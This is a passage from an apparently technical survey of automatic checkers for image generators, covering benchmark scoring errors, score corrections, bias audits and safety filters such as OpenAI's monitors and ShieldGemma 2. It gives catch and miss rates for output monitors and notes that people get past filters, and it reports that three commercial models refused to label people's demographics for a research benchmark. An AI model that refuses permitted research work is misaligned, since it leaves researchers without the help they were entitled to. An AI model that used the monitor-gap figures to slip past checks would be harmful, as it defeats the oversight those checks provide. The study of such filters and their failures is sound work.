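The error also hid that the test was nearly solved. With rewritten prompts, Gemini's automatic score was 82.1, equivalent to failing on about 18% of images, but people found only 3.3% wrong. They also judged about 95% of the images from the other three recent generators correct. Kamath and colleagues point out that papers often reported gains of 2 or 3 points as progress. For a generator that is already right 95% of the time, a rise from 82 to 87 on GenEval mostly means that the detector recognises more of its good images.

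*Mage-Flow* (2026) still reports GenEval scores, with 0.83 for Nano Banana Pro, a newer Google generator, and 0.87 for Qwen-Image. In the re-test, the automatic score was 17.7 points too low for the Google generator it covered and 11.0 points too low for Qwen-Image. Those errors differ by 6.7 points, which is more than Qwen-Image's 4-point lead, so the lead is poor evidence that Qwen-Image follows prompts better.

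### Why the gap grew

Kamath and colleagues attribute the detector's errors to newer generators, whose images look less like COCO's photographs. Those photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector correctly identified the table in an image from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labeled the table in Bagel's image a bench. In another Bagel image, it labeled a toothbrush above a bus a bird, probably because birds in COCO are often in the sky.

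These examples are convincing, but the gap could also have grown without any change in the detector's accuracy. Suppose a checker always passes 80% of good images and 19% of bad ones. If 42.5% of the images are good, as for Stable Diffusion 2.1, it passes 0.425 × 0.80 + 0.575 × 0.19 = 45%. This is close to the true share because the false passes nearly balance the false blocks. If 93.1% are good, as for Gemini, it passes only 0.931 × 0.80 + 0.069 × 0.19 = 76%, because there are too few bad images for false passes to offset the false blocks. Both results are within a point of the real scores. A checker with these error rates is right about four times in five, close to the 83% measured in 2023.

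*GenEval*'s figures also suggest that the detector was too strict from the start. The detector scored IF-XL at 61% and people scored it at 72%. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the scores were 50% and 57%. The human scores cover only 100 of the prompts, however.

However, constant error rates don't fit every generator. People rated Qwen-Image and Gemini almost equally on the original prompts, but their automatic scores differ by 6 points. With rewritten prompts, people rated Flux and Bagel equally, but their GenEval scores differ by 6.5 points. So the detector rejects good images from some generators more often than from others, though the differences don't simply follow the generators' age. Probably both causes contributed to the growing gap. To separate them, Kamath and colleagues would have to report false passes and false blocks for each generator, not only the net difference.

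Replacing the detector with a VLM doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Elfatairy and colleagues built a detector-based checker for prompts with negation and compared it with VLM judges on 600 images. Their checker passed 85.0% of the images that people accepted, and the best VLM judge passed 84.1%. Either would therefore score a nearly perfect generator far too low.

### VLM checkers on newer generators

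Kamath and colleagues tested whether VLM checkers drift by measuring AUROC separately for each generator. AUROC does not depend on the share of good images, so it avoids the problem with the net difference. They used Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). With VQAScore, which uses one question about the whole prompt, each VLM separated good and bad images well for generators older than itself and less well for newer ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA, which uses questions about each atom.

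Kamath and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images affect a VLM less when the question is about a single atom. They report that each of the three VLMs began to decline after its own release, which favours their explanation over another possible one, that newer generators make subtler mistakes. An image from Stable Diffusion 2.1 may lack half of what the prompt asked for, while one from Gemini may have only a wrong count, which is harder to detect. But subtler mistakes should affect all three VLMs from the same generator onwards.

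The evidence is limited, though. People accepted only 2.5% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the AUROC on its images depends on about ten correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image came out shortly before Qwen3-VL, so only the two older VLMs were tested on generators newer than themselves. Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA may drift in the same way over a longer period.

### GenEval 2 and its scores

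GenEval 2 makes prompts harder by increasing the number of simple parts, or atoms, so that a VLM can still check each one. It has 100 prompts for each length from three to ten atoms, and half of its objects are not in COCO. The shortest prompts are phrases such as "two metal toys", while one of the longest describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants.

People judged images from the same eight generators. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, but only 35.8% of its images were entirely correct, even though 85.3% of its atoms were right. With the original prompts, Gemini got 84.4% of the atoms right. If its mistakes were independent and equally likely for every atom, it would satisfy 60% of the three-atom prompts and 18% of the ten-atom prompts. It actually satisfied 58% and 4%. Long prompts are therefore harder than their number of atoms alone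 would make them, probably because they contain more counts and relations. Gemini drew 99% of the objects correctly, but only about 70% of the counts and positions.

Scores have risen since then. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports a Soft-TIFA geometric mean of 34.2 for FLUX.2-Klein-9B with one image per prompt. The score rose to 71.5 when a program checked each image and then edited or redrew it, using the image model up to 32 times. The share of entirely correct images was probably lower than this score, as it was for all eight generators in Kamath and colleagues' study. The program also used a larger version of Qwen3-VL, GenEval 2's official checker, for some of its work, so shared errors may account for part of the gain. Checking the images with a second, unrelated VLM, as in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, would help to detect this. If scores keep rising at this rate, GenEval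 2 will soon need its own human re-test.

### Closed checkers that change or disappear

Many benchmarks use GPT-4o as the checker. Kamath and colleagues object that it is closed and that OpenAI keeps changing it and could withdraw it. If OpenAI withdraws it, nobody can reproduce the published scores. Scores from different months may not be comparable, because a rise of 3 points could come from the generator or from an update to the checker. Kamath and colleagues recommend open VLMs, whose parameters anyone can store.

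An open checker makes scores reproducible, but it doesn't make them accurate. GenEval's detector is open and still gives the same result for Bagel's dining table as it did in 2025. Researchers can get both reproducibility and accuracy by storing the images and human labels along with the scores. When the checker changes, they can measure the new one's error rates on the labelled images without collecting new labels. They then rescore the older generators' images so that the same checker scores every generator in the comparison.

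### Correcting a score

An operator can audit a checker in three steps:

1. Choose images at random from the generator's output, and have people label them without knowing the checker's verdicts.
2. Calculate what share of the good images and what share of the bad images the checker passes.
3. Use these two rates to correct the score for the whole set.

The sample that people label has to include images the checker passed, because labelling only the rejected ones reveals false blocks but no false passes. The labellers should not see the checker's verdicts, because seeing them influences the labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of a text judge, lists visible verdicts as a weakness of its own labelling form.

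The correction comes from a 1978 method by Rogan and Gladen for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If g is the pass rate for good images and b is the pass rate for bad ones, then

observed pass rate = g × share good + b × (1 − share good)

share good = (observed pass rate − b) / (g − b)

Suppose people label 200 images and find 167 good and 33 bad. The checker passes 150 of the good ones, or 90%, and 10 of the bad ones, or 30%. If it passes 80% of the full set, then (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 83% of the images are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two rates as an example and shows that a checker with these rates overstates the score of any generator whose true share of good images is below 75% and understates the score of any generator above it.

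With very few labels, the correction can give absurd results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one dataset had only three labelled examples of one kind, and three of its four corrected scores were below zero. The correction also magnifies errors when the checker is weak, because the formula divides by g − b. In the example, dividing by 0.6 makes any error in the observed pass rate 1.7 times as large. If a checker passes good and bad images equally often, g − b is zero and no correction is possible.

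### Sampling error

Scores also vary by chance, because a benchmark tests only a sample of the images a generator could make. For a score s from n independent images, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

For a generator that scores 90% on 553 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09/553) = 0.025, or 2.5 points either way. That is as large as many of the gains reported in papers. The margin for the difference between two such generators is about 3.5 points if their results are independent, and smaller if both tend to fail on the same prompts and the analysis compares them prompt by prompt.

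Making four images for each prompt reduces the margin less when those images tend to succeed or fail together. If all 2,212 images were independent, the margin would fall to 1.25 points, but if the four images for a prompt always had the same result, it would stay at 2.5. *GenEval* reports that overall scores vary by 1 or 2 points when only the random starting noise changes. A gain of 2 points in a single run is therefore weak evidence of a better generator.

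More images reduce sampling error but not the checker's bias. GenEval's score for Gemini would still be far too low with a million images.

### Using hand labels and automatic verdicts together

In the audit, people judged 167 of 200 images good, which gave the operator a direct estimate of 83.5%. Lee and colleagues compare using such labels alone with using them to correct a checker's verdicts. According to their formula, a checker that is equally accurate on good and bad images would in this case have to be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can give a smaller margin of error than the labels alone, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. For a generator that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is about 96%.

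Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the checker's average over all the images and subtract its average error on the labelled ones:

estimate = average verdict on all images − average of (verdict − human label) on labelled images

In the example, the checker passes 80% of the full set. On the 200 labelled images, it passes 160, or 80%, while people pass 83.5%. Its average error is therefore −3.5 points, and subtracting that from the full-set rate gives an estimate of 83.5%. The method requires no assumptions about how the checker works, and it can use graded scores such as Soft-TIFA's. But if the checker is inaccurate, the margin of error can be larger than with the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the automatic verdicts less weight when they are less accurate.

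The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for 200 randomly chosen labeled images and 10,000 other images with automatic verdicts, assuming 83% of the images are good.

| Method | Checker passes 90% of good and 30% of bad images | Checker passes 98% of good and 5% of bad images |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Correction with the two error rates | 7.8 points | 2.5 points |
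| Prediction-powered inference | 5.1 points | 2.3 points |
| PPI++ | 4.3 points | 2.2 points |

Adding 10,000 automatic verdicts to the 200 labels helps little with the weaker checker, but with the better one it cuts the margin of error by more than half, and the choice of method hardly matters.

The older correction, which uses two error rates, has one advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labelled images come from easier prompts than the full set. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid as long as the checker passes the same share of good images and the same share of bad ones in both sets. Prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate in this case because the checker's average error changes with the share of good images.

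### New labels for each generator

A checker's pass rates for good and bad images may not hold from one generator to another. In the re-test of GenEval, pass rates of 80% for good images and 19% for bad ones fitted both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini. Applied to Qwen-Image's score of 81.4, the same rates imply that (0.814 − 0.19)/(0.80 − 0.19) = 102% of its images are good, which is impossible.

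Correcting a score with error rates measured on another generator can also move it further from the truth. In the earlier apple example, generator Y scored 82% although only 60% of its images were good, because the checker passed 70% of its bad ones. If the correction uses the 30% rate measured on another generator, the score rises to (0.82 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 87%. If it uses Y's own rate, the result is the true figure, (0.82 − 0.70)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 60%.

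Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data from language models. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another. One judge's raw verdicts placed the more accurate model 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, placed the more accurate model ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, because the judge was barely better than guessing on that model's answers. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for every model, with their margins of error, and making weaker claims when the rates are poor or differ between models.

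A checker's error rates can differ even between two versions of the same generator. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium images, each picked by a VLM from 16 samples, with single images from a version trained further on GenEval's detector score. In the first human check, people put the trained version 5.5 points ahead. On the same images, a separate detector showed a gap about twice as large, because it missed more of the original version's correct images than of the trained version's. A VLM checker showed no gap.

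A small audit may not detect such differences. *DefaultShift* used 300 labelled images in total to measure how accurately its checker named colours in images from a standard generator and two faster versions. Accuracy was 93.3% for the standard generator and 89.5% and 90.7% for the faster versions. The 95% interval for the larger difference runs from −4.6 to 12.0 points, so the checker might be equally accurate on both generators or much worse on the faster one. An operator would need about 430 labelled images from each generator to reduce the margin of error on such a difference to 4 points.

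## Counting what captions and answers say across many images

A generator's tendencies in depicting people, like a tendency to make apples red, show up only across many images. For example, it might draw a woman 95 times out of 100 for "a photo of a nurse". To audit such tendencies, researchers generate hundreds of images from prompts that leave an attribute unspecified, and have a VLM caption each image or answer a question about it. They then count the words or answers and compare the shares with a baseline, such as half women and half men.

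### Two early audits of occupations

In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) used prompts such as "a person who works as a nurse" for 83 professions and made nine images per prompt with each of three generators. In a later version of the paper, they asked BLIP-2 "the person looks like a male or a female?", which worked better than the other wordings they tried. By this count, about 29% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew were women. All nine engineers were men, and seven of the nine nurses were women.

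With only nine images, the 95% interval for the share of women among the nurses runs from about 45% to 94%. The small sample also affects the summary score, the average distance between each profession's share of women and one half. This score was 0.36 for Stable Diffusion and 0.20 for minDALL-E. But a generator that picked men and women by tossing a coin would score about 0.14 with nine images per profession, so chance could account for much of minDALL-E's score.

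BLIP-2's gender labels matched a human expert's on 99.2% of the generated images, but the expert skipped images where the gender was unclear. On Adience, a collection of real face photographs, BLIP-2's labels were correct 82.4% of the time and CLIP's 65.8%. Cho and colleagues also used BLIP-2 to identify clothes, with questions such as "Is the person wearing a suit?", and its answers matched a person's 91.7% of the time. In Stable Diffusion's images, 35% of men and 19% of women wore suits.

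In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 on 146 occupations from US labour statistics. One model captioned every image. A second, BLIP, answered the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?", which doesn't mention gender. The researchers then counted words such as "man" and "woman". On average, 30% of the gendered captions mentioned a woman, although women make up 47% of workers in these occupations. The gap was largest for clerks, at 57 percentage points.

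These percentages leave out every caption or answer without a gendered word. This hardly affects the captions, since 97.7% had one, but only 45.6% of BLIP's answers did. If BLIP's answers mention gender more often for women than for men, they overstate the share of women. But fewer than 1% of the captions used a neutral word such as "person", so the captioner assigned a gender almost every time, even if some of the figures were ambiguous. Luccioni and colleagues therefore treat the captions as one piece of evidence, not as the truth about the images.

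### Letting a language model choose what to count

Both audits could find only the habits that the researchers had thought of. *OpenBias* (2024) instead uses a language model to read each prompt and propose attributes that it leaves open, with a question and a list of possible answers for each. LLaVA-1.5 answers the questions for every image. The attributes are then ranked from balanced to one-sided by a score based on entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. The method found habits unrelated to demographics, such as a tendency towards one brand of laptop or colour of train.

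LLaVA's labels matched those of FairFace, a classifier trained on labelled faces, 92.8% of the time for gender, 72.3% for age and 55.9% for race. In a user study, the method and the participants agreed on the most common answer 67% of the time. *OpenBias* acknowledges that biases in the language model and the VQA model carry over into the results.

The language model can also overlook an attribute or reject a useful one. *MineTheGap* (2025) gives the example of a prompt for a hedgehog in a handwoven rattan basket. OpenBias proposed checking the type of animal and the material of the basket, but discarded both because the prompt already specified them, and found no bias. *AutoDebias* (2025), which uses a VLM to find biases in the images themselves, reports 91.6% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. However, its test used only images that clearly showed the target bias, and some of its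 categories, such as spiky hair, were finer than OpenBias was designed to detect.

### A checker trained to label people

General VLMs are much better at labelling gender than age or race. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a checker, ImageGuard, on images that people had labelled. Two people labelled each image, and a third joined when they disagreed. The table gives the checker's F1 scores against human labels before and after training.

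| Attribute | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| Age (4 groups) | 0.610 | 0.828 |
| Race (5 groups) | 0.546 | 0.807 |

The researchers could not use GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro for this task, because these models refused to label people's gender, age or race.

The benchmark has 236 prompts of the form "a person who is/has …", completed with character traits, appearance, activities or illnesses instead of jobs. The fairness score measures how far the labels are from an even split:

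score = 1 − H/log n, where H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

p(i) is the share of images in group i, and n is the number of groups. The score is 0 if all groups are equally common and 1 if every image falls into one group. It is 0.12 for 70% men and 30% women, and also for 70% women and 30% men, so the score measures the size of an imbalance but not its direction. If an auditor pools the prompts, a generator that draws every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man can get a 0.

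For nearly all of the 15 generators, race had the worst score of the three attributes. PixArt-α scored 0.833 on race, which is what a generator would get if about 95% of its images showed one group and the rest were split equally among the other four. Gender scores ranged widely, from 0.002 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.394 for Show-o. Show-o's score corresponds to a split of about 85 to 15.

All three audits tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the results varied with the prompts. Women made up 29% of the people in its images in *DALL-Eval* and 38% of its gendered captions in *Stable Bias*. Its score of 0.014 in *T2ISafety* corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43. The checkers also differed, but occupations probably bring out stereotypes that prompts about traits and activities don't, so each audit's percentage depends on its prompts as well as the generator.

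### How the checker's errors enter the count

Suppose 30% of a generator's images show women, and the checker labels 5% of the women as men and 10% of the men as women. It reports

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 35.5% women

If 30% of a generator's images show women and the checker mislabels both men and women 17.6% of the time, as BLIP-2 did overall on the Adience photographs, it would report 37% women. The generator would look more balanced than it is because there are more men to mislabel. The correction with two error rates, described earlier, recovers the true 30%.

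Errors that depend on the job are a more serious problem. Luccioni and colleagues cite earlier research in which captioners associated women with shopping and men with snowboarding. A captioner with such a language prior may take an apron as a sign of a woman and a toolbox as a sign of a man.

A generator might draw equal numbers of men and women as bakers, all in aprons, and as mechanics, all with toolboxes. If the checker labels 20% of the male bakers as women and 20% of the female mechanics as men, it reports 60% women among the bakers and 40% among the mechanics, a stereotype that the generator doesn't have. If another generator drew only men as bakers, the same checker would still report 20% women, partly hiding a real stereotype.

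Correcting these results with average error rates makes them worse. Across both jobs, the checker mislabels 10% of men and 10% of women. With these rates, the corrected share of women among the bakers is (0.60 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 62.5%, further from the true 50% than the raw 60%. The auditor needs human labels for each occupation, or at least for each group of occupations with similar clothes and tools. The auditor can also edit the apron or toolbox out of some images and count how often the checker changes its answer.

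### Can anyone read gender or ethnicity from a synthetic face?

A generated nurse isn't a real person, so there is no fact about the nurse's gender or ethnicity for a checker to get right. Luccioni and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that you can't determine a real person's gender or ethnicity from their appearance either. Fixed labels also exclude some people. None of the captions in their study used the term "non-binary", although some of their prompts did.

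One reply is to measure only how a figure appears to viewers. *DALL-Eval* asks BLIP-2 what the person "looks like", and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) describes gender labels as perceived presentation. This is reasonable, since stereotypes in pictures work through what viewers perceive, but viewers can disagree, especially about ethnicity.

Cho and colleagues stopped labelling race because it is a social category that appearance doesn't determine, and measured skin tone on a ten-step scale instead. Skin tone is easier to define, but their best automatic method matched trained annotators exactly for only 3.4% of images and differed from them by 2.25 steps on average. Balestrio found that blush and warm make-up, which generators often add to women, can also make the measured skin tone darker.

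Another reply is to use clusters instead of labels. Luccioni and colleagues combined four descriptions of gender with 17 of ethnicity to make 68 prompts, and generated 2,040 images from them. They used BLIP to turn each image into a vector and sorted the vectors into 24 clusters of similar images. Then they assigned each picture of a worker to a cluster. The largest cluster, made up mainly of images from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified gender, received 40.1% of these pictures.

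This method doesn't assign a gender or ethnicity to individual figures, but researchers still apply these labels in a weaker form when they describe a cluster by its most common prompts. The clusters also reflect how the generators depict, say, a Black woman. The next table compares the share of women according to each method. The last column is the average share of images in clusters where "woman" was a leading term.

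| Generator | Captions | BLIP's answers | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38.0% | 37.8% | 38.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 33.5% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| DALL·E 2 | 20.0% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

The methods agree closely on the overall shares. The second and third both depend on BLIP, but the captions come from a different model, so the agreement is fairly good evidence that the totals are right. The methods could still make the same errors about particular occupations that cancel out in the totals.

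The third reply is to have people label a sample. This measures viewers' perceptions directly, though not a figure's "true" gender, and shows where viewers disagree. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) collected people's ratings of bias in images from five generators and found that the usual automatic measures only partly agreed with them. An operator should recruit raters from the places where people will use the generator.

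### Choosing a baseline

An equal split is the simplest baseline, and *DALL-Eval*, *OpenBias* and *T2ISafety* all use it. Luccioni and colleagues instead use the make-up of the US workforce. The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. In the fifth of occupations with the most women, 86.8% of US workers are women, and 83.0% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images fell into the clusters associated with women. That is slightly too few compared with the workforce but far too many compared with an equal split. In the middle fifth, 47.1% of workers are women and 32.2% of the images fell into those clusters, which is too few by either baseline.

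The choice depends on the purpose of the audit. Workforce statistics show whether a generator exaggerates existing differences, so they suit an audit of accuracy. An equal split suits an operator who doesn't want the generator to repeat those differences. US statistics are a poor standard for a service with users worldwide, and an equal split among five racial groups doesn't match the population of any country. An equal split also depends on how the auditor defines the groups, since merging two of them changes each group's target share.

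A third baseline is the generator's training data, which would show whether the generator amplifies what it learned. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) points out that this is hard to estimate for web data because training captions differ from the prompts people write. It avoids the problem by measuring how the shares of men and women in pictures of lawyers change with the generator's settings. This comparison needs no external baseline, but it can't show whether any of the results are acceptable.

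### Audits from 2026

Recent generators still have strong defaults, but not all in the same direction. In January 2026, Balestrio made 400 images with each of four neutral prompts on two commercial generators, and labelled them with DeepFace, a face-analysis program. The table shows the percentage labelled as women.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8 | 86.5 |
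| "an individual" | 8.0 | 89.8 |
| "a person" | 36.2 | 99.0 |
| "someone" | 72.5 | 99.5 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and ordinary labelling errors couldn't plausibly explain them. An auditor who tried only "someone" with GPT Image 1.5 would have concluded that it favours women. Pooling the two generators' results would also mislead, because the combined share of 61.5% women describes neither generator.

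DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people from both generators as white, although Gemini's images had darker and more varied skin tones on average. *BiasIG* (2026) found a similar contrast between attributes in eight older open generators, most of which were fairly balanced by sex but much less so by race. Checkers are also least reliable on race, so the race figures most need human labels.

A newer version of an image generator can be less balanced by gender than an older one. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, using 8,000 images of 20 occupations and five prompt wordings. On average, the share of women in the generators' images was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. Stable Diffusion XL was more skewed than both the older 1.5 and the newer 3 Medium. The effect of the wording grew with each generation, so an audit of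 a recent generator needs several phrasings of each prompt.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Most of its 51,300 images come from prompts that specify a person's sex, occupation, and ethnicity or nationality. Other prompts leave out one of these. An auditor can compare the two kinds of prompt to separate what a generator produces by default from how it depicts a group the user asks for.

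A generator can also draw the right number of women and still depict them differently from men. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of images in which the generator draws the requested man or woman, but the man does the job while the woman poses for the camera. Counting men and women would not reveal this difference, so an auditor has to ask a second question about each image, such as "Is the person working or posing?", and compare the answers for men and women.

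## Blocking unsafe images before anyone sees them

A safety filter checks each generated image against the operator's content policy, rather than the prompt, just before the user would receive it. It has to classify each image individually, unlike an audit, which adds up labels over thousands of images. If an image's score crosses a threshold, the service withholds it. Early filters compared images with a fixed list of concepts, while newer ones take the written policy as part of their input.

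### Fixed lists of concepts

The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is built on CLIP. It calculates the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the finished picture and 17 stored vectors, each standing for a forbidden concept. Every concept has its own threshold t. The checker blocks the picture if, for any concept,

similarity(image, concept) − t(concept) + a > 0

The adjustment a is normally 0. It rises to 0.01 if the picture resembles one of three further concepts that concern young children, which makes the checker stricter. Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.20 and a picture's similarity to it is 0.195. Without the adjustment, the result is −0.005, so the picture passes. With it, the result is 0.005, and the program returns a black image.

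This takes very little computing time, but all 17 concepts are sexual, so the checker doesn't screen for gore or hate symbols. It also inherits CLIP's weakness at recognizing relations between the things in an image. A picture of a man bandaging an injured woman and a picture of him attacking her contain much the same things, so a single similarity score may not separate them.

Q16, also from 2022 and based on CLIP, learned from people's ratings instead of a list of words. Its developers trained one vector to represent photographs that people had rated as morally good and another to represent those rated as morally bad. A new image gets the label of the closer vector, so there is no threshold to set. Q16 covers more kinds of harm than the Stable Diffusion checker. However, it gives only one verdict and no reason for it, and that verdict depends on the moral standards of the people who rated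 the photographs.

Other classifiers return a separate result for each kind of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that accepts text and images. The model returns an overall flag, a flag and a score for each category and, where relevant, the type of input that triggered each category. Developers can ignore the flags and apply their own thresholds to the scores, such as a stricter one for violence on a children's site, but they can't add categories.

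### Giving the model a written policy

ShieldGemma 2, which Google released in 2025, is a VLM with 4 billion parameters. Its input is an image, the text of one policy (for instance, that images must not show excessive blood and gore) and a question about whether the image violates that policy. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible first words of the answer:

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

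If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.50, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375. A threshold of 0.5 would let this image through, and a threshold of 0.3 would block it. The calculation resembles VQAScore, except that "Yes" now means the image is unsafe, so the tendency of many VLMs to answer "yes" too often would cause false blocks.

Google compared ShieldGemma 2 with three other models on its own test sets. The table gives precision and recall, in percent, for detecting unsafe images.

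| Model | Sexually explicit | Dangerous content | Violence and gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 87.6 / 89.7 | 95.6 / 91.9 | 80.3 / 90.4 |
| Gemma 3, same size | 77.7 / 87.9 | 75.9 / 94.5 | 78.2 / 82.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.3 / 97.7 | 84.4 / 99.0 | 40.2 / 100 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 47.6 / 93.1 | 67.8 / 47.2 | 36.8 / 100 |

GPT-4o mini caught every violent image, but six in ten of its flags for violence were wrong. ShieldGemma 2 missed about a tenth of the violent images, and four fifths of its flags for violence were correct. Google made ShieldGemma 2 by further training Gemma 3, a general model. The first two rows show that this training mostly improved precision for sexual and dangerous content, and recall for violence.

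*SafeVision* (2025) describes a filter that checks for several categories of unsafe image at once. The filter receives the image with a policy that defines the categories, and it returns the category that applies, with an explanation if the operator wants one. It has no numerical threshold to adjust, because the verdict is text. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model. ImageGuard, the checker from *T2ISafety*, also covers several kinds of unsafe image.

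OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes an open model that reasons from whatever policy a developer supplies, and tests it on text. Classifiers with fixed categories could be more accurate if they are trained on tens of thousands of carefully labelled examples, and the model's reasoning can take a lot of time and computation. That suggests using a trained classifier for a stable category with plenty of labelled examples, and a model that follows a written policy for rules that are new or change often.

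### OpenAI's checks, from GPT-4o to Images 2.5

OpenAI's image services use a VLM that OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, or monitor. It is trained to reason about content policies before deciding whether to allow or block what it checks, which is either the text and images that go into the generator or the picture that comes out. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, do not give a numerical threshold for the monitor.

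OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an early version of the system, from when the company replaced ChatGPT's earlier DALL·E 3 generator with one built into GPT-4o. The chat model could refuse a request, and separate checks could block the prompt or the finished image. OpenAI reported that with the separate checks alone, 95.5% of results were not unsafe and 94.1% of harmless requests went through. When the chat model could also refuse, the share of results that were not unsafe rose to 97.1%, but the share of harmless requests that went through fell to 85.6%.

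By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a request went through three checks:

1. A language model compares the request with the policy and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator.
2. The monitor examines all the text and images that the generator would receive, and can stop the generation.
3. The monitor examines the finished image and can block it before the user sees it.

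The second check considers uploaded images and instructions together, because the combination can break the policy even when neither does alone. A portrait of a politician is harmless, and so is a request to add handcuffs, but the result could be a convincing fake of an arrest. The third check is needed because a generator can add things nobody asked for, and some requests don't reveal what the picture will show. The same monitor does the second and third checks, so if it misinterprets a policy, it may make the same mistake in both.

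Unsafe images can also be diagrams or text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that an expert on biological weapons examined infographics and other pictures from the previous version and found a few accurate enough to possibly help a novice. The monitor therefore also applies a biological policy, which OpenAI tested on 772 images. The policy's recall and precision were "comparable" to those of the company's text filters, but the card gives no figures for either. People have found ways around safety filters, so OpenAI also reviews conversations for biological misuse afterwards and suspends some accounts.

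### Video frames and scene descriptions

Captions can also help block unsafe content. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video generator, says that the system screens video frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. A description lets a text classifier check a video, and it can summarise in one sentence an event that no single frame makes clear. But captions often omit details, and a description may omit the one that breaks the policy, so the system must also screen the frames.

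To test these output checks, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts (prompts meant to produce forbidden content) through a version of Sora 2 that didn't refuse requests, so that refusals wouldn't affect the results. The test also measured how often the checks blocked harmless videos.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
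| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The self-harm filter missed the fewest unsafe videos and blocked the most harmless ones, as a stricter threshold would. But a difference in thresholds alone doesn't explain why the extremism filter caught a larger share of unsafe videos than the violence filter while making fewer than a third as many false blocks. Extremist content was probably easier to recognise in this test.

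### How much the image check adds

The card for Images 2.0 lets readers compare the prompt check with the image check. OpenAI generated images from adversarial prompts and used an automatic grader to decide which images violated the policy. OpenAI then counted how many of the violating images each check would have caught. The test covered the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and uses tools before it makes the image.

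| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the image check caught 598 of the 685 violating images, or 87.3%, and the prompt check caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27 images. If the two checks had failed independently, they would both have missed about 20, so their failures were only slightly correlated.

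Both checks did worse in thinking mode. The image check caught 76.9% of the violating images and the prompt check caught 47.8%. OpenAI says the thinking model is trained to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so it produces far fewer violating images. Those that remain may be less obvious and so harder for any check to catch. Unsafe images that got past both checks made up almost the same share of all generated images in the two modes (0.87% and 0.84%). A service can therefore reach the same overall result with a weaker filter if its generator is more cautious.

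These figures depend on the grader, which is itself a model. It judged each image ten times and OpenAI used the consensus, but repetition reduces only random errors. If the grader and the monitor both fail to recognise the same hate symbol, the test counts the image as safe. If the standard set contained 50 such images, the image check would have caught 598 of 735 unsafe images, or 81.4%, instead of 87.3%.

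### The results for Images 2.5

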